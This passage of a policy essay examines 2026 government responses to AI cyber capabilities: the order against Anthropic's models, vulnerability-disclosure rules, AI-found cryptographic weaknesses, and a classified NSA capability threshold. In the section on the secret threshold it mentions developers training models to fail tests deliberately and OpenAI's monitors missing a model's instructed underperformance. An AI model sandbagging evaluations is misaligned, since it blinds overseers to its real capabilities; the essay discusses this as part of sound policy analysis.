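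Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported behaviour more than 99% of the time, but it concedes that the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often too. If attackers could already get the same outputs elsewhere, the filter mostly inconveniences ordinary programmers and adds little security.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for rating failures of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first measure is "capability gain", which is low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing. The second is breadth, the number of different offensive tasks the failure makes possible. The other two are how much effort an attack would then take and how easily other people could learn the technique. In June, Anthropic's case was mainly about capability gain and the officials' was about breadth. With a scale that included both,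 the two sides would at least have argued about the same question.

### Reports of a classified test

Another explanation for the order spread at the same time. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. Tom's Hardware suggested that this helped explain the government's sudden ban.

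Later reporting greatly weakened the claim. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites The Economist's defence editor, who wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This corrects the version CSIS passed on, in which Mythos could breach the systems in hours.

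None of these accounts gives the exercise as a reason for the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) attributes the order to a separate dispute. The closest support for a link is a Washington Post report, relayed by Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But the Post connected the damaged trust with Anthropic letting more organisations use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The exercise may well have added to the general alarm, but so far its link with the order is a guess based on timing.

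### When the baseline keeps rising

Each new model becomes part of what attackers already have, so the next one always seems to add little. Suppose that each of twenty successive models raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model. A government that compared each model only with its predecessor would never find a reason to act, even though the twenty models together made the novice nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

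Companies can also use each other as an excuse. Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 in June, and OpenAI could have pointed to Claude. Each would have been right that withdrawing only its own model would achieve little, but withdrawing both might have achieved something.

California's wording prevents this by excluding other foundation models from the comparison. A regulator could get a similar result by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2023. The drawback is that an answer anyone can get from ten free models would still count as a dangerous addition, even though blocking it in an eleventh model would protect nobody.

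Governments need a separate baseline for each of two decisions. To decide whether to block an output, officials need to know what attackers could get today without it, so the comparison should include every other model. To decide whether hospitals and water companies need stronger defences, they should compare today's dangers with those of a few years ago, whichever model caused the change. The exploit that all eight models could write was therefore a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, though it would be a good reason to make sure that everyone had installed the patch.

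This doesn't fully solve the problem of companies excusing each other, which needs rules that apply to all of them. It also matters whether a baseline can come down. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the letter, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Officials therefore have more reason to treat an ability as permanently available when downloadable models have it than when only a company-run service does.

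### Small additions that build up

AI can make an attack much faster even when the attacker could do every step without it. Suppose an intrusion requires twenty routine tasks, each of which takes two hours with a search engine and ten minutes with a model. Each answer saves less than two hours, but together they cut the work from 40 hours to a little over three, so a gang could attack twelve companies in the time that one used to take.

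This is a sound objection to judging answers one at a time, but not to the criterion itself, because analysts can apply the criterion to the whole campaign. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, the tools were mostly public, and Claude contributed the labour. But in practice a provider may see only a few of the twenty tasks.

### Speed and reliability

Public information may also take a lot of work to use. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) that had become public in January and February. The model's training data ended before then, so it couldn't have memorised an exploit.

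Mythos produced its first proof-of-concept exploit for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. The exploits matter more than the crashes because crashing a computer is much easier than taking control of it.

The time saved matters because system owners are slow to install patches. Suppose a water company takes 14 days to install a patch, and a skilled attacker needs 10 days to turn the published patch into an exploit. The company is exposed for four days. If a model can write the exploit in six hours, the company is exposed for almost all 14 days, more than three times as long, even though the attacker learned nothing that wasn't public.

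A defender of the criterion can accept all of this, because a slow or unreliable source doesn't offer the same help as a fast and reliable one. But the criterion then becomes harder to apply, because someone has to measure how long each alternative takes and how often it works. Anthropic did not report these measurements for the eight models. What a legal exclusion for public information covers would also change over time, since an unpublished exploit might be widely available online within days.

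### A lead of a few months

The last objection is that restricting the best models is pointless because models with downloadable weights soon catch up. TechSpot puts the usual gap at about six to eight months, but there may be no gap for a particular output, as with the exploit that Kimi K2.7 reproduced.

A six-month lead can still help defenders a good deal. If the best model finds a serious flaw today and the vendor and its customers take three months to patch it, most of them will be safe before a downloadable model can find the same flaw. The lead does almost nothing for an old medical device that will never get a patch. Its value also depends on whether defenders can use the better model in the meantime. Project Glasswing was set up to give them that access, and by June it had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

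The June order therefore had a drawback as well as a possible benefit. It shut out defenders for two weeks or more, including some NSA analysts, and Defense One relays that the agency's red teams also lost access. More than 100 security experts wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking away the best defensive tools was dangerous. The first claim weakens the second, because if other models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little.

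The letter's two claims can both be true only if Mythos was better at some things that matter to defenders, even though many models could do what Amazon's report showed. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Officials feared that the public could reach those stronger abilities through Fable 5. If they were right, leaving it online would have given attackers the whole six-month lead at once. If attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't get elsewhere, as Anthropic held, the order used up nearly three weeks of the lead.

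## Newly found flaws and broken cryptography

A flaw that nobody else knows about can help attackers a great deal because no search engine or testing tool will supply it, while an exploit they can already get elsewhere adds little. Details of an unknown flaw are also sensitive no matter who holds them, since even a well-meaning researcher can lose a laptop or make a careless remark that shows attackers where to look.

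Researchers who find such a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. An intelligence agency can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to spy.

### How the United States decides whether to tell the vendor

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. For example, the Treasury might want banks to fix a flaw that the NSA wants to use against a foreign ministry.

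An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat, run by the NSA, notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, they get seven more to settle the matter before it goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies.

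The charter lists many questions for them to consider. Most come down to five:

- how widely people use the product, and where
- how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw
- how likely others are to find it or get hold of it
- whether the vendor can fix it, and whether users would install the fix
- what it is worth for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations.

The charter doesn't assign weights to these factors, but some cases are easy to decide anyway. A flaw in a radio that only one hostile army uses is a better candidate for secrecy than a flaw in a browser used throughout the government. A flaw in a popular phone is harder to judge, because terrorists and hospital staff may carry the same model.

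The third question covers theft as well as discovery because an agency can lose the advantage of knowing about a flaw even if no rival rediscovers it. The NSA lost its advantage this way when someone stole the exploit that was later used in NotPetya.

Short of disclosing a flaw publicly, the board can also publish advice that reduces the danger without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell allied governments about it in secret. In 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but the number it withheld is secret.

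The VEP covers only flaws that the government holds. If a company's model finds a zero-day (case C) and the company tells only the vendor, the VEP's board doesn't review it. If the company also tells the NSA, the flaw might enter the process, but a classified annex exempts some flaws that agencies obtain through partner agreements or sensitive operations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular finding from an AI laboratory has been through the process. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is biased anyway. He is an independent security expert and a critic of the NSA, but even people who don't share his distrust can see that it is awkward for the NSA, the country's main codebreaking agency, to run the secretariat.

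### China's 48-hour rule

The Chinese government relies on companies as well as its own agencies to find flaws. Since September 2021, companies that provide software and network hardware in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The same rules restrict publishing a flaw before a fix is ready and forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

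Two days is rarely long enough to write, test and distribute a patch, so the state usually learns of a flaw while it can still be exploited. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. This sharing gives spies the opportunity to use a flaw, but it doesn't prove that they have used any particular one.

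The government also expects to hear early about flaws in other people's software. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of servers use to keep records. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

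Neither the United States nor China sorts flaws into ordinary and sensitive ones in advance. American officials weigh each flaw that reaches them, while Chinese officials collect nearly all flaws and decide later. The Chinese rule is much easier to apply, since nobody has to judge how dangerous a flaw is before reporting it, but it creates a large store of unpatched flaws that someone could steal.

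### Thousands of flaws at once

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. The model had identified thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser, according to cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026). These included flaws in core parts of Linux, in the video software FFmpeg, and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. CSIS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber uncovered similar flaws. A year earlier, the Berkeley researchers' discovery of 15 zero-days had been a notable result.

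The "thousands" of flaws are those the model identified. Someone then has to confirm that each one is real, a maintainer has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Suppose a model reports 3,000 flaws, reviewers confirm 2,000, and maintainers can fix 50 a week. Fixing them all will take 40 weeks. If a rival's model can find the same flaws after 26 weeks, 700 will still be unpatched.

Confirming a discovery can also take longer than making it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on the cut-down version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Software flaws are often easier to check, because a tester can run the exploit.

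Finding flaws in bulk changes the answers to the VEP's questions, especially whether others will find the same flaw. Suppose five foreign groups are looking, and each has a 20% chance per year of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds within a year. If AI raises each group's chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to 97%. A rival will then probably find within a year a flaw that the NSA could once have hoped to keep to itself for much longer, which strengthens the case for telling the vendor.

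Having ten departments and agencies discuss each flaw may work for a few dozen disclosures a year, but not for thousands. Officials would have to write general rules instead, such as disclosing every web browser flaw unless an agency objects within a day.

The US government's clearinghouse for such findings is called GOLD EAGLE. CSIS argues that the executive branch should act as a clearinghouse that sets priorities and shares guidance, a role that an executive order began to spell out in June 2026. Which flaws get fixed first matters a lot when maintainers can't fix them all. In the example above, the 700 flaws left after 26 weeks could be bugs that crash old games or ones that let attackers into hospital networks. CSIS also wants Congress to pay for repairs by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which often run important systems with hardly any security staff.

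A clearinghouse has its own risk because it needs a list of serious, unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to foreign spies. It could reduce this risk by recording only the affected product and the flaw's severity until a patch is ready, and leaving the technical details with the vendor.

AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them, but CSIS notes that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. It also cites some experts' warning that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. A maintainer who accepts fifty AI-written patches without checking them might therefore add several flaws while removing fifty.

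### PHP and the early leak

Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw secret until the patch is out. In October 2026, that secrecy failed for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of the world's websites (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. The NSA later told organisations to patch PHP.

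Word got out before PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

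A rumour was dangerous here because anyone can read PHP's source code. Before AI, someone who heard that PHP had a critical flaw would have had to search a huge program for it themselves, and most people would have given up. Now they can have a model search, and because of the rumour, they can be confident there is something to find. So the existence of a flaw can be sensitive information, even without technical details.

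The PHP flaws would have been an easy case for the VEP because PHP is very widely used, the flaws were critical, others were likely to find them, and they could be fixed. The right course was to fix them as fast as possible and then tell everyone, and the leak made each day of delay more dangerous.

### HAWK

Most of the cryptographic flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were programming mistakes in software whose underlying mathematics was sound, so the maintainers could patch them like any other bug. By July, the model was also finding weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

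HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to prove who sent a message or issued a software update. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break most of the signature schemes in use today. In 2022, NIST asked for more post-quantum signature schemes, meaning ones that should resist such a computer. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third.

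Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK took about 60 hours to find and cost roughly $100,000. The person working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of mathematics, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

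The attack used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points on which its security depends. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack but hadn't determined whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. The attack roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits. For the smallest version, it cuts the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

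Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack with working code on 28 July. PostQuantum.com (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had no part in the work, described the HAWK result as very meaningful but pointed out that it contained no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. Such findings are harder to keep secret because other people have the same tools.

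### What changes when people rely on the cryptography

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, by contrast, affect cryptography that is in use. The companies told the US government about them before the public, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found them.

AI models produced both results, and both fit the description "a new attack on cryptography". Starting with HAWK and changing one fact at a time helps explain why one became a published paper and the other effectively became a state secret.

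Suppose first that a messaging app had already adopted HAWK. Publication would have put the app's users at risk, but Anthropic could have told the company, waited a few weeks for an update, and published as planned. If a broken scheme is already in use, that is a reason to delay publication, though often only for a short time.

Suppose that a utility had built HAWK into 100,000 electricity meters, which it replaces every 15 years. Keeping the secret for a few weeks would make no difference, because it has to last as long as it takes to replace the cryptography.

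Next, suppose that thousands of companies in fifty countries use it. Anthropic could no longer tell the people affected without, in effect, telling everyone. The finder of an ordinary flaw can tell the vendor and keep the secret from attackers, but that is mostly impossible when use is this widespread.

Finally, if there were no other scheme to switch to, a warning would frighten users without giving them much to do except disconnect. If there is a replacement, the government can tell people to adopt it without explaining what is wrong with the old method. This is one of the VEP's middle options and is close to what US agencies did in December.

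A third result shows that these four factors aren't quite enough. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on structured lattices, which underlie important post-quantum standards. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explained that the AI had found a much faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems, but that the method was still too slow to be practical, even with a suitable machine. These standards are in use, a great many people rely on them, and replacing them would take years. Anthropic still published the research, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government.

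| | HAWK, July | Structured lattices, November | Withheld weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth of reliance | None | Wide and growing | Wide |
| Time to replace | None needed | Years | Months for the AI companies, years for governments |
| Is there a fix? | Larger keys or another scheme | Other post-quantum methods | The post-quantum standards |
| Could anyone carry out the attack now? | Only against weakened versions | No | Not publicly known |
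| Outcome | Published | Published | Withheld |

The missing factor is how close the attack is to being practical. If it needs a machine that may not exist for decades, publishing it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The December weaknesses are presumably closer to practical use, but this is an inference from the companies' decision to treat them differently.

An attack that is still years away can matter today if data must stay secret for a long time. Under a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret plus the number of years needed to replace the cryptography is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old method. Suppose a health service needs to keep records secret for 10 years, will take 4 years to switch, and faces a practical attack in 8 years. A record sent just before the switch must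 stay secret until year 14, but anyone who copied it in transit can read it from year 8.

This applies much more to secrecy than to signatures. A spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later, but a forged software update works only if the target computer still accepts the old kind of signature.

### The official assessments

Several government bodies commented on the withheld weaknesses between 2 and 3 December, and their statements gave rather different impressions.

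| Source | Assessment | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies, joint statement | The advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
| NSA, separate notice | The discoveries, alongside concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat" | Operators of national security systems should "immediately accelerate" the switch |
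| Britain's NCSC | The discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms in use, but there is "no immediate threat" | Keep to the existing timetable, with the highest-priority systems done by the end of 2030 |

The three agencies were the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The wording of the second row comes from the part of the notice reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the British assessment, as reported in Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The prime minister's office agreed that the risk might be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

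The NSA put its name to both American texts on the same day, so it presumably thought them consistent, and they can be. The joint statement denies that the threat is both immediate and widespread, but the threat could still be serious and some years away, or affect only a few targets. A threat can be "significant" without being "immediate", since "significant" refers to severity. The NSA's sentence also groups the discoveries with quantum computing, so it doesn't show how the agency would rate the discoveries alone.

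The NSA's notice was also for different readers, the people who run classified and military systems, whose secrets may have to last for decades. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A threat ten years away can therefore be a reason for these operators to act today, whereas a shopper's card number will have expired by then. Some of the urgency also predated the discoveries. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that these systems already faced an NSA deadline of 1 January.

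Whitehouse made the same distinction. He said that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, that it would remain "the domain of national security", and that people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. He seems to have meant that an attack would take the resources of a state. If so, the likely attacker in this case does determine whether the discovery is a matter for the security services or the police.

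The timetables are harder to reconcile than the statements. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems off the old standards by the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier, although they had planned to take several more years. Britain left its 2030 date unchanged. Matishak and Martin reported that a June executive order gave US agencies until 2030 to switch the encryption of their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old standards. The two companies know exactly what they found, so their haste is worrying. But they also run modern systems that they can update quickly, and they have unusually valuable secrets to protect, including their models' weights.

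### What outsiders can't check

These statements omit the name of any algorithm, how much an attack would cost, whether it would need a quantum computer, and whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid, but the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. His statement is valuable as a second expert opinion, but it may rest on the same evidence as the first.

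People tried to fill the gap with inference. Soghoian collected several of their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that it had been briefed and that people should assume RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. These are the two older families of methods that protect most websites.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.
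- The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of those curves, was broken.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories.

Other reports were more reassuring. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bloomingbit (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

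Some of these claims may be compatible, because cryptographers call a method "broken" when any attack on it does better than its designers promised. HAWK was broken in this sense in July, even though nobody could have attacked its larger versions. P-256 could also be broken in this sense and still protect a bank transfer this year, but nobody outside the small group with access can say whether that is true.

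Efforts to keep the secret can also reveal it. Before Anthropic published its lattice research in November, a cryptographer it had briefed posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short string computed from a text. The text is hard to recover from the hash, so he could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it in advance. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches, and Aaronson recounts that someone used Gemini and Fable to try plausible titles until one matched. The NSA's advice in December had a similar weakness, because its list of methods to remove also showed where to look for flaws.

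### Whether to withhold

The best argument for withholding is that publication can't be undone, while a withheld result can still be published later. If hospitals and power companies need three years to replace their cryptography, publishing a practical attack on the first day would expose them for all three years, and they could do little to speed up the replacement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government should make this decision because it has a strong interest in encryption. His view suits a company that wants good relations with Washington, but someone has to decide, and a laboratory isn't well placed to judge how a flaw would affect military communications.

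The benefit of withholding a weakness depends on how long others take to find it, and there are reasons to expect they will find it soon. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two American companies also found weaknesses separately within a few months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If so, a rival might be able to find a weakness about three months after Anthropic did, possibly before Anthropic had finished replacing its own systems and years before governments had replaced theirs.

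The announcement may have shortened the delay. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the best attack on AES, the model kept concluding that there was nothing to find, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to keep trying. Whitehouse has now told codebreakers everywhere that there is something to find. The warning was probably still worth giving, because few organisations would have hurried without it.

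*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of the case for withholding. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports "responsible disclosure" of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because mathematics doesn't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. It would also weaken the process by which people come to trust cryptography, in which many experts try to break it and fail.

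Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument in their joint statement, but they had apparently already slowed their own cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. The sources said that the NSA was also considering a requirement for security clearances, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal rules or how anyone would enforce them.

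A first-look rule would bring the United States closer to China's system, though only for code-breaking. It would give defenders early warning but also give the NSA's codebreakers a new method before anyone else could protect against it. The VEP exists to settle this conflict. For the public to have any confidence in the rule, the government would at least have to say that findings from AI companies go through the VEP and that its board can order their disclosure.

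Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was bound to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is right about the monopoly, but a delay can still be useful. Six months would be enough for the AI companies to replace most of their own cryptography. His complaint about the harm done by secrecy is stronger, because organisations without solid information may rush their upgrades and cause failures, or spend money replacing a method that was never at risk. A hospital with one overworked engineer needs to know which systems to change first, and the advice to "move to post-quantum cryptography" doesn't include that information.

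The government could give people more evidence without revealing the attack by naming the affected algorithms and ranking them by urgency. If the attack is practical enough to run, a laboratory could also let outsiders choose a secret key and then show that it can recover the key, as one can with HAWK's weakened version, while keeping the method private. Naming the algorithms would help attackers somewhat, but serious ones have presumably read Valsorda's analysis too.

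A long pause in research carries a risk that withholding a single result doesn't. Governments are telling everyone to move to newer standards that experts have studied for less time than the old ones, and the November results have lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind some of them. Green wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was still choosing replacements for the older standards. If the American laboratories stop looking for flaws, hospitals and banks may spend years installing a method whose weaknesses someone else finds first.

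## The US government's classified threshold

The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 are secret because of what people could do with them. The United States has also classified the threshold it uses to decide which AI models need special handling, and the administration has refused to release the rules that go with it. AI companies publish their capability thresholds, even if the wording is vague.

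### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a test for AI models and a voluntary framework for their developers.

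A "classified benchmarking process" measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

Under the framework, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
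2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and the NSA designates it the same day. The government could have the model to itself until the end of the month. Trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, would get it next, and the public would get it after them. The 30-day limit applies only to the time before the partners get access, so the order doesn't limit the total delay before public release. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the cut was a compromise with officials who opposed regulation.

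Designation is a restriction, but another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

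### What the order leaves undefined

The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The phrase could refer to finding zero-days, carrying out a whole intrusion, or helping beginners do either. It is therefore unclear whether the order would cover a model that is very good at breaking cryptography (case E) but very bad at finding its way around a company network (case D).

It is also unclear who sets the threshold. One sentence of the order requires the agencies to determine it, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. That phrase could refer to the threshold itself or only to the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside could catch errors.

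The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A&O Shearman advised interested companies to approach the agencies early. This is sensible advice, but it favours companies that already have contacts in Washington. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

### The argument for a secret threshold

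One reason to classify a test is that companies could train their models on a published one, which can distort the result in either direction. A model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is. But a developer that wants a low score to avoid a delay could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the same skills on others. OpenAI's monitors often failed to notice when Astra underperformed because it was told to, so the NSA might not notice either.

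But this justifies hiding only the test questions. Driving examiners tell learners what they must be able to do without giving them the route. The NSA could likewise announce that a model is covered if it can take over a well-defended company network without human help, while keeping the test networks secret. Classifying the questions is also not enough to keep them secret. If the NSA runs its test on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read every question in its logs.

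The other common reason is that a test can reveal what the state can do and what it fears. If one task copied an unrepaired weakness in the equipment that controls American power stations, publishing the task would show foreign spies where to look. But a general description of the threshold from the NSA, similar to the definition of the Critical level that OpenAI made public in 2025, would tell them very little about those power stations.

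A better reason for secrecy is that judging a model's marginal contribution, or how much it would help a foreign intelligence service, requires knowing what that service can already do. The NSA learns this mainly by spying. A model that can break into a certain make of phone adds little if a rival can already do so, but a great deal if the rival has tried for two years and failed. The NSA couldn't explain such a decision in public without revealing what it knows about the rival. This would justify keeping part of the reasoning secret in some cases, but it doesn't show that the whole standard has to be secret.

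### The argument against it

Developers can partly predict how the secret threshold will apply to them, although critics say they can't. The order lets a company ask about a model it is still developing and lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a large laboratory can find out about a particular model before release. Planning a year ahead will be harder, because there is no model to test yet. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* also points out that most laboratory staff don't have security clearances, so a laboratory's engineers may be unable to read the agencies' explanation.

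The uncertainty is a bigger problem when companies release models often. If a company releases a new model every eight weeks, a 30-day wait is more than half the time between releases. A start-up whose staff have no security clearances might not know whether to expect this wait until its product was nearly ready.

The objection that outsiders can't contest a decision is stronger. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that agrees to a voluntary request may also have no formal decision to challenge.

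Because the process is secret, the NSA is more likely to correct a wrongful designation than a wrongful clearance. A developer whose model is wrongly designated has a reason to complain and can do so in private. But no developer has a reason to object when its dangerous model is cleared, and the hospitals and banks at risk don't know that anyone made a decision.

The threshold can also change without notice. The agencies have to "maintain" the test, and it would be useless without updates, since models have outgrown so many other tests. A published threshold would have to change too, but people could see the changes. Suppose two rivals submit equally capable models in the same month and the NSA designates only one. The threshold may have changed between the two decisions, the scores may have fallen just either side of it, or an official may have favoured one company. The Center for American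 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The left-leaning think tank offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that it has happened, but a secret threshold would make it very hard for even an honest official to disprove such an accusation.

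Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take extra time, and centres that rely on defence contracts aren't fully independent of the government, but they could at least catch a faulty test.

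PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. If its staff answer to the White House, it will be less useful as a check on the other agencies.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

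OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early case of a company holding back a model at the government's request. OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* announced that the company would start with a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to, and that it had told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies. Sam Altman called the change "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites a later Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

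The restriction covered all three versions of the model, including the cheapest. OpenAI described the middle version, Terra, as competitive with its earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. Unless Terra was better at hacking than its general performance implied, holding it back can't have done much for security, because it added little to what people could already get from GPT-5.5.

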